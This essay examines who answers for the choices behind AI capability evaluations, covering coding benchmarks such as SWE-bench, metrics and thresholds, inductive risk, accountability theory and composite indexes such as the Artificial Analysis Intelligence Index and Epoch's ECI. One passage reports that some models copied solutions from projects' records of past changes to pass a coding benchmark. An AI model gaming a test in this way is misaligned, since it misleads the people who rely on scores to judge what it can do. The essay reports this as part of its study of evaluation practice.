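# Who answers for the criteria and benchmarks used to judge AI capabilities

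## What evaluators choose and what it means to answer for it

An AI evaluation produces evidence about what an AI system can do. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments, customers and researchers use those scores to judge how useful or dangerous the model is.

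An evaluator is whoever designs, selects or runs an evaluation. Every evaluator has to decide what to test, how to score it and what score counts as high, and no single theory settles these decisions. Two evaluators can therefore study the same model, make no mistakes, and reach different conclusions. Accountability concerns who must explain and defend these choices, to whom, and what happens if the choices were bad.

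### Can a model do a software engineer's work?

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a software engineer's work must first pick a criterion, the property or standard by which to judge the system. "Doing the work" could mean repairing faults in a program without help or making human programmers faster, and a model can do one without the other. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models of the time could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in a leading coding benchmark on their own. METR presents the two results together in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

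SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task starts from a resolved issue, usually a bug report or a request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The programmer who resolved the issue also supplied tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. The model has to write its own fix, and those tests determine whether it succeeded. Other tests check that the change has not broken anything else.

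Another evaluator might reasonably want different tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, they increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and some have tests that check too little to catch incomplete ones. Frontier models' scores on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

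A model also needs a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and budget with which the evaluator runs it. The choice of harness can even change how many tasks are scored. The research group Epoch AI scores models on 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for one Claude model and all 500 for later ones. Epoch AI expects its own omissions to have a negligible effect. Even with OpenAI's 23 omissions, a model that solves 75% of the 477 tasks would score between about 72% and 76% on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing ones. That difference is small, but launch announcements sometimes promote smaller leads. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, sensibly checked its own harness for SWE-Bench Pro by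 first reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. It also published its hardware settings, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes.

The metric is the function that turns a model's output into a number. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators can confuse the metric with the criterion, and then can no longer ask whether the metric was a good one. METR's 2026 study shows why this matters. The usual metric for SWE-bench Verified is the share of tasks on which the model's code passes the tests. METR asked instead whether the people who maintain the software would accept the code. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below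 the automated pass rate. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, some for poor style and some because the change broke other code or did not fix the problem.

METR also uses a different kind of metric, the time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon and includes a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

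Both metrics depend on a human comparison, which is itself a choice. In the maintainer study, METR resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw 34% became 50%. The average gap is 24 points with this adjustment and 35 without it. Evaluators should make the adjustment if they want to compare models with accepted human work, but not if they want to predict how often a maintainer will accept a model's changes. For time horizons, the human comparison is hard to obtain because human experts are slow and expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that when METR revised its task set, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

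Evaluators also choose the threshold, the score or finding at which a conclusion or an action follows. Nobody has fixed the score at which a model "can do" engineering work. A 50% chance of success may be enough where a programmer can spot a failure in a minute, but far too low where the failure would reach a hospital's records. METR tried a looser threshold in its maintainer study, counting any change that a maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The models' scores were still roughly half their scores on the automated tests, so the conclusion did not depend on the threshold in this case, though conclusions often do.

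Finally, evaluators choose how to word their findings. METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models could do, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers revise their work after review. A less careful writer could use the same figures to claim that AI code fails inspection half the time. The figures also don't describe the models of late 2026, since the newest model METR included was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it called this weak evidence. Among only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These choices concern a single benchmark, and evaluators who combine several into one number must also decide how much each should count.

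### Abilities have more than one defensible definition

No amount of further testing would settle some of these disagreements. "Software engineering ability" is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that, unlike height, no one can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Psychologists have worked on the problem since at least the 1950s. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes up two of their requirements. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), so a model that is above average on one mathematics benchmark should be above average on another. Scores should also distinguish one ability from another (discriminant validity). If scores on a coding test correlated as strongly with scores on a history test as with scores on other coding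 tests, it would be a poor measure of coding in particular.

The usual way to make this exact is a latent factor model. In its simplest form, with one ability *f*, the score on benchmark *j* is

*x*ⱼ = λⱼ*f* + *e*ⱼ

where λⱼ is the strength with which the benchmark responds to the ability and *e*ⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that benchmark, luck included. With enough benchmarks a statistician can estimate *f* from what the scores have in common. The method has a limit that matters for coding tests. If two benchmarks both draw on public code that models saw in training, their scores will agree partly because of memory, and the estimate of *f* will absorb the memory along with the skill. Nor can the statistics show that *f* deserves the name "software engineering". Somebody has to argue for that.

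*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning conferences, calls for better benchmarking practice and supplies a checklist. It warns that an unnoticed weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the ability they are meant to measure leads to unsupported scientific claims and, later, to policy without a sound basis. A checklist can make an evaluator state a definition of the ability, but other evaluators need not accept that definition.

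### A threshold depends on the cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that evidence alone cannot set a threshold. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Anyone would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, to use Rudner's example. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

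A little algebra shows how much turns on this. Suppose an evaluator must either clear a model or flag it as dangerous, and that the evidence gives a probability *p* that it is dangerous. Let *L* be the loss from clearing a dangerous model and *C* the cost of flagging a safe one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Clearing the model then has an expected cost of *pL*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Flagging is the cheaper course when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

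*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L*, the loss from clearing a dangerous model, is nine times *C*, the loss from flagging a safe one, the evaluator should flag a model once the probability that it is dangerous passes 10%. If *L* is 99 times *C*, the threshold falls to 1%. If two evaluators agree on all the evidence and give a model a 5% probability of being dangerous, the one using the first ratio will clear it and the one using the second will flag it. They can't determine what *L* and *C* ought to be by experimenting on the model. The two losses may also fall on different people. A developer bears much of *C*, in delay and lost sales, while the public may bear most of *L*, which is a reason to ask who chose the threshold.

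Evaluators could report only the probability *p* and leave the threshold to officials. Rudner anticipated this response and replied that reporting *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again raises the question of how sure to be. His reply is somewhat hasty, and later philosophers have criticized it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but gives a new argument for his conclusion as it applies to scientists who advise policy makers. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, also concede that some versions of the argument fail, and hold that no formal method can resolve the trade-offs in scientific enquiry.

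Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives the reply that is more telling for evaluations. She points out that scientists risk error at every stage, including when they choose a method and classify the data, so the official who receives *p* never sees most of the judgements behind it. Her best example comes from a study of dioxin and cancer in rats that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists read the same microscope slides of rat livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven experts of 1990 could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote. Pathologists will make dioxin look safer if they call every doubtful growth harmless, and more dangerous if they call every one a cancer.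 Maine relaxed its dioxin rule after the 1990 reading.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Experienced software engineers looking at the same material judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. If someone repairs the benchmark by deleting the broken tasks, their choice of list will determine which tasks remain and may change how models rank.

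Douglas also points out that moving a test's threshold cannot reduce false alarms and missed dangers at the same time. Reducing both takes a better test, which usually costs money. METR, for example, revised its time-horizon tasks, raising the total from 170 to 228 and doubling the number of long ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, which still leaves an evaluator plenty of room to choose between caution and optimism.

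### Who answers, and to whom

If judgement is unavoidable, someone should answer for it. The standard account of what that involves comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition fits evaluators well enough if one asks who answers, to whom, for what, by which standard and with what consequence.

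Many kinds of actor could answer for an evaluation. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists AI companies, government AI safety institutes, academics, independent researchers and specialist organisations such as METR. Benchmark makers and the operators of public leaderboards could also answer for one. Each has a weakness. Companies have the expertise and access but also an interest in good results. Outside organisations may depend on the companies they assess for future business. Government institutes are more independent but expensive to run. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that in the usual arrangement "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

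Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. An evaluator may face several of them, each applying different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Other researchers will ask whether the statistics are sound, a customer will care whether the score predicts useful work, and a regulator with legal powers, such as those in the EU's AI Act, may worry most about a danger the evaluation missed. The evaluator answers for the choices from criterion to wording, and a forum that sees only the final score cannot ask about most of them.

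Accountability differs from openness because it involves consequences. Bovens argues that transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to respond to critics. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports an independent audit that found 15 to 24% of the benchmark's cases unsolvable. The benchmark was open to inspection, but when the auditor raised the problem in its public repository, nobody had to reply and nobody did. OpenAI's retraction comes closer to accountability, since Bovens allows for voluntary obligations and for informal consequences such as a damaged reputation. Outsiders can also impose consequences. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already removed the benchmark from its rankings after finding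 that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Even a determined forum may struggle to find the right person to question. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people shape the conduct of a large organisation that no one in particular seems answerable for it. Coding scores have the same problem, because each person who contributed to a misleading score can blame another. Volunteers wrote the original tests for their own purposes, long before anyone thought of using them to grade AI. The benchmark makers turned those tests into tasks, annotators screened the tasks, an evaluator built the harness, and someone in a communications office may have written the sentence about the score that people remember.

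Bovens describes four ways to address the problem. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. These remedies work better for a ministry than for a benchmark, because the people who contribute to a coding score work for different organisations and have no common superior. The most workable adaptation is probably to hold the organisation that publishes a conclusion responsible for every choice it relied on, including those it inherited. That would have given OpenAI a reason to audit SWE-Bench Pro before recommending it.

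### A fair procedure where people disagree

Knowing who must answer does not settle what a good answer would be. Two people who weigh *L* and *C* differently may both be reasonable. Health services have faced a similar difficulty for decades, because they must decide which treatments to fund and people disagree about the principles. The philosopher Norman Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argued that people who cannot agree on principles may still be able to agree on a fair process. Daniels and Sabin (2008) give the process four conditions. Decision makers must publish their reasons, and the people affected must be able to accept those reasons as relevant. There must also be a way to revise decisions in the light of new evidence and arguments, and a way to enforce the first three conditions.

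An evaluator could adopt this fairly easily. It would publish how serious it had assumed each kind of error to be and explain why those assumptions were relevant to the people at risk. Improving its own position in the rankings would not count as a relevant reason. It would also give critics a way to contest a threshold or a broken task, and an outside body would check that this process worked.

*The ethical canary*, an article on priorities in health care, criticizes the framework for leaving it unclear which reasons are relevant, and points out that people disagree about procedures as well as principles. In *What do hospital decision-makers in Ontario, Canada, have to say*, hospital chief executives in one Canadian region judged their own institutions by the four conditions and found ample room for improvement, most of all in enforcement. A fair procedure can also give a threshold legitimacy,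 but it cannot fix a faulty measurement, such as a test that rejects correct code.

### Three checks

Evaluators and their critics have three main tools for putting these ideas into practice. One is pre-registration, which means recording an evaluation's aims, methods and planned analysis, with a time stamp, before anyone sees the results. It is meant mainly to prevent selective reporting, in which an evaluator publishes favourable results and leaves out others that it obtained or could have obtained. A forum can compare the finished account with the plan.

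Public methodology review means publishing a method so that outsiders can criticise it and the evaluator can revise it. It works best before many people rely on the method, and it depends on somebody reading the criticism.

In a third-party audit, an outside organisation checks someone else's evaluation or claim. People often confuse this with third-party evaluation, in which the outside organisation measures the system itself. METR's maintainer study was an evaluation because it measured models directly, while the LessWrong auditor examined the benchmark without testing any model. Auditors can examine evidence that the public never sees if the audited party gives them access. Deborah Raji, a researcher who has carried out such audits, told the 2024 workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation, their work has little standardisation, and the organisations they audit face little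 accountability for the findings.

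## Composite indexes: who decides what counts and how much

Customers and journalists often want a single number for how capable a model is. A composite index provides one by combining the results of several benchmarks, and whoever builds it must decide which benchmarks to include and how much each should count. Two such indexes are in wide use. Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand. Epoch AI produces its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting a statistical model to benchmark scores. Its staff don't pick a weight for each benchmark, but they make other choices that have a similar effect.

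### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its index on 27 October. The index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, in four categories that each count for 25%.

| Category | Benchmark | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office software | 5% |
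| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% |
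| General | HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% |

Artificial Analysis chooses the benchmarks and the weights itself. It also built two of the nine, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together carry 30% of the weight. Its investors include the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, according to a disclosure in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the index's weights, grading rules, prompts and version history. It acknowledges that the index has limitations, but calls it a more useful way to compare language models than any other existing metric. The company wants realistic tasks and fewer chances for developers to tune models to the questions. Those aims explain why it dropped some older benchmarks, but not why FrontierCode should count for 15% and Terminal-Bench for 10%, since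 many other sets of weights would serve the same aims equally well.

Some choices are harder to notice than the weights. On AA-Briefcase, AI judges compare pairs of submissions and also check each one against a list of requirements. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. To average this rating with percentages, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%. An extra 100 Elo points then add 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 4,000 instead would halve that effect, as would halving the benchmark's weight. The three judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses three to reduce favouritism, but other developers have no model on the panel.

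The index also changes often. The table below gives the category weights for the five main versions of 2026. Until version 5, the company called the first category "Agents".

| Version | Launch | Work tasks | Coding | Science | General | Top model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | GPT-5.2 |
| 4.1 | June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | Claude Fable 5 (with fallback) |
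| 4.2 | September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 4.3 | September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| 5.0 | October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The "Intelligence Index" kept its name, but its criterion changed along with the weights. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0 replaced three familiar tests with tasks closer to the work that people are paid to do. The categories have also shifted, since Humanity's Last Exam counted towards science and its successor, HLE-Diamond, counts as general.

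Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 in August 2026 and 51 in September, under version 4.3. Readers who saw only the two numbers might think the model had got worse. When it launched version 4.2 in September, Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major model launches, then brought some forward because models were improving so quickly. It now has a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, which, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, uses the same family of statistical methods as Epoch AI's index.

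Artificial Analysis has also increased the weight it gives to benchmarks whose tasks or answers developers cannot see, from 20% of the index in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, trailed the leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5. The gap may have grown partly because models tuned to public questions do worse on hidden ones. But it is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are not among the private benchmarks, so the new tests may simply require skills that open-weight models lack.

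### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses many more benchmarks. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 and reports ECI scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests. Different models have been tested on different benchmarks, so a plain average would penalise any model tested mainly on hard ones.

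Epoch AI deals with this by using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

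The slopes act as weights. Epoch AI compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML, so an ARC-AGI score gives a more precise estimate of a model's capability. Near the midpoint, the information in a score grows with the square of the slope, so if the two benchmarks were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI result would count for roughly seven times as much as a WeirdML result. That ratio is calculated from the data, but it also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI chose to include and on its assumption that one kind of capability lies behind all the scores.

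It made other decisions before fitting anything. It takes each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, which favours models that do well when run expensively. It rescales multiple-choice tests so that guessing earns zero. It also corrects for known faults in a benchmark. For example, it puts the error rate at 43% in the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, so it treats 57% as a perfect score and converts a raw 40% to about 70%.

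Epoch AI publishes its code and discloses in its *Overview* who paid for the research behind the index. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, and some of its safety researchers worked on the paper. Epoch AI has full rights over the index and describes it as independent, but Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, helped develop the method.

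The ECI has changed too. It launched with nearly 40 benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). In 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the index's model, which treats each capability as a range of plausible values. Barry (2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*) gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty as a reason for the switch.

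The new version's equations cannot handle scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 99.9%. The choice of replacement value could matter, because on ARC-AGI the formula predicts 99.9% for a model with an ECI of about 178 and 99% for one with an ECI of about 167. A model's other scores will reduce the effect on its estimated ECI, though perhaps not eliminate it. In November an outside critic, Tim H (2026), reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the index.

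### Weights can decide the winner

Suppose model A scores 90, 60 and 50 on three benchmarks, and model B scores 70 on all of them. With equal weights, B wins by 70 to 66.7. If the scores stay the same but the first benchmark counts for half and the others for a quarter each, A wins by 72.5 to 70. A wins whenever the first benchmark has more than about 43% of the weight and the other two split the rest equally. A is the better choice for someone who mostly needs the first skill, and B for someone who needs all three equally.

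The same kind of choice can decide close results on the real indexes. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Opus is four points ahead on FrontierCode, and Astra is four points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Artificial Analysis moved one percentage point of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus's lead would shrink by 0.08 points. Moving 12.5 percentage points would erase a lead of exactly one point. That is a large change, but the company has changed its category weights by as much as 12 percentage points between versions.

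The two indexes have also ranked the same pair of models differently. Version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led on the ECI by 166 to 164. Lee's breakdown by subject is more useful than either ranking. Astra set a record of 170 when Epoch AI fitted the scale to mathematics benchmarks alone, while Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken both models on the ECI with a record score of 174.

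### Ranking by rank

An index maker might try to avoid weights and scales by averaging each model's rank across the benchmarks, but then adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on three of five benchmarks. A's mean rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A wins. Then add a third model, C. Three benchmarks rank the models A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A's mean rank becomes 1.8 while B's remains 1.6, so B wins, although neither A nor B has changed. B's developer could therefore put B on top by releasing C, a model that is worse than B on every benchmark.

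The economist Kenneth Arrow (1951) showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* that this difficulty is general. He was studying how to combine voters' rankings of candidates, but benchmarks can take the place of voters and models the place of candidates. His theorem, in its standard form, concerns four conditions on the rule that combines the rankings:

- The rule must produce a complete and consistent overall ranking, whatever order each benchmark puts the models in (unrestricted domain).
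- If every benchmark ranks one model above another, the overall ranking must do so too (the Pareto condition).
- The overall order of two models must depend only on how the benchmarks order those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No benchmark may be a dictator, whose order for every pair of models prevails whatever the other benchmarks show.

Arrow proved that with at least three models and a finite number of benchmarks, no rule can meet all four conditions. Averaging ranks violates the third. Comparing each pair of models by a majority vote of the benchmarks meets the third but can violate the first, because A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

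Philosophers of science have met the same problem. Thomas Kuhn argued in the 1970s that scientists judge theories by several criteria, including accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that no single algorithm determines how to combine them. Two reasonable scientists could share the criteria and still choose different theories. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable algorithms and no neutral way to pick one. Samir Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn versus Arrow*, treated the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates. Arrow's theorem then appears to support the stronger conclusion that no algorithm is acceptable, if acceptable means satisfying the four conditions.

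Okasha also described a way out, taken from the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's theorem applies when the criteria only rank the options. If the criteria also show by how much one theory beats another, and those amounts can be compared across criteria, some rules meet versions of all the conditions. Michael Morreau (2015) objected in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn Vindicated* that a theory's simplicity is fixed, so scientists don't need a rule that covers every conceivable ranking. His objection is weaker against an index, because the index's maker needs a rule that will also work for models nobody has built yet.

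Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) applied these ideas to AI in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They examined eleven ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, and seven cardinal ones, which combine numerical scores. For each they measured diversity, meaning how much the order of the models differs from task to task, and sensitivity, meaning how much the overall ranking shifts after changes that should not matter, such as adding irrelevant models to an ordinal benchmark. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. Index makers usually add varied tasks to make an index more representative, but doing so may also make its ranking less stable.

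### Someone must justify the common scale

The Intelligence Index and the ECI use numerical scores, not just rankings, so Arrow's theorem does not show that either is impossible or arbitrary. A weighted average ranks models A and B in the same order whether or not model C is included, and it meets Arrow's other conditions. But it treats a point on one benchmark as worth a fixed number of points on another, and someone has to defend that ratio.

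An evaluator's defence of its method can matter even when the weights are equal. With scores of 90, 60, 50 for A and 70, 70, 70 for B, B leads by 70 to 66.7 on average. Suppose the first benchmark consists of true-or-false questions, so that a model that guesses will score 50. If the evaluator rescales the scores so that guessing earns zero, as Epoch AI does, A's 90 becomes 80 and B's 70 becomes 40. A then leads by 63.3 to 60 with the same weights. Both rescaling for guesses and reporting the raw scores are sensible practices.

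Some ways of building a common scale make a model's score depend on other models again. Epoch AI fits all its data together, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when new results for other models arrive. Elo ratings have a similar weakness. Artificial Analysis reduces it by freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model enters the index. This keeps published scores stable but leaves out anything later comparisons might show.

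Critics of the ECI have also questioned the scale itself. *General capability*, an essay posted on a forum, compares the scale to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. A gain of 20 ECI points need not mean the same increase in ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, partly because a single scale of difficulty cannot represent tasks that are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

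Epoch AI accepts part of this. It says that an ECI value means nothing by itself, that specialised models may score low despite being excellent in their field, and that equal steps in the index need not be equal steps in anything else people care about. It offers one outside reference point, which is that a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. This helps give the numbers meaning, though METR's scale rests on its own assumptions. METR has in turn used a version of the ECI in its assessment of Anthropic.

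### What a science of benchmarks can settle

Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, wrote the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and believes they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Part of his work is explaining why they have driven progress despite their flaws.

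A large part of his answer is that rankings can be more reliable than scores. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Benjamin Recht and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, made by following the original procedure. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed. The original scores were therefore misleading as measures of accuracy but still useful for telling which model was better.

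Language models are harder to rank because their developers train them on different data, and some have had more training relevant to a given test than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. So at least some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in training, and experiments can measure how much. If all the benchmarks ranked the models identically, the weights given to each benchmark would not affect the models' order.

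This approach has practical limits because outsiders can rarely retrain the leading commercial models freely, and a customer buys a model as it is, including whatever practice it has had. Index makers also can't determine by experiment how much physics should count relative to office work. Researchers can find out whether a ranking is stable, carries over to new tasks and predicts useful work, but someone still has to decide what the index is for.

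### Ranking a model or a service

That decision also affects what may enter the ranking. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 at the top of version 4.1 with a score of 60, four points ahead of any other model. It labelled the entry "with Opus 4.8 fallback", meaning that Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5 on some requests. It also noted that Fable 5 was unavailable and named Claude Opus 4.8 as the most intelligent model that people could use.

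There is a good case for ranking such combinations. Customers care about the answer they get and may not mind which model wrote it. If a developer sells two models only together, testing one alone would measure a product that nobody can buy.

The case against is that a combination can win without any model having improved. A service that sends each request to whichever of A and B is better at that kind of task would score 90, 70 and 70 on the three benchmarks, an average of 76.7, and beat both models. A researcher tracking progress in AI would be wrong to count that as a more capable model, and a developer with a single model could fairly complain about the comparison. A label helps careful readers, but people tend to drop it when they quote the ranking. Separate lists for models and services would be better. Each entry's cost should appear beside its score, because a service may run several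 models to answer one question. Artificial Analysis has published the average cost per task since version 4.1. Among the ten highest-scoring models it showed in version 5, that cost ranged from $0.96 to $13.04.

### What a developer or user can do about a bad ranking

Neither organisation appears to have a formal appeals process. A developer that objects to its position can complain, publish its own results, or persuade others that the method is wrong. In Bovens's terms, index makers explain themselves to a large, scattered forum that can damage their reputation but cannot order them to change a score.

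Artificial Analysis does correct mistakes. Until September 2026, its version of the coding benchmark SciCode stopped programs after 60 seconds, so it could mark correct but slow code as a failure. The company raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. In November it regraded every model on CritPt after the benchmark's authors improved the grading. These corrections fix the ranking from then on, but they don't help a customer who has already signed a contract with the wrong supplier.

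Private tests stop developers from tuning models to the questions, but they also make scores harder to contest, because a developer can't check whether a failed task was broken. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this by releasing a public sample of AA-Omniscience, adjusted to give results consistent with the private set. Epoch AI's public code gives critics more to examine, but anyone can tune a model to the public benchmarks in its index. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may lead it to overestimate some models. It also accepts that developers may report only flattering scores, but replies that it includes results from its own tests and independent leaderboards whether or not they are flattering.

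Both organisations can fairly answer the complaint that they make too many choices by saying that somebody has to make them. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, points out that developers know much more about how to raise scores than anyone knows about how to create meaningful tests for the best models. But not everyone has to accept the same choices. Soon after the ECI's launch, a member of the Epoch AI team described plans to let users who disagreed with its selection of benchmarks define their own.

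For most users that would be a better remedy than an appeal. Artificial Analysis already publishes the results for each benchmark, and in version 5 six models each lead at least one of the nine. A law firm that mainly needs a model to read long documents could ignore the overall ranking and start with GDP.pdf, where Muse Wonder Full came first but met every requirement on only 33% of the tasks.

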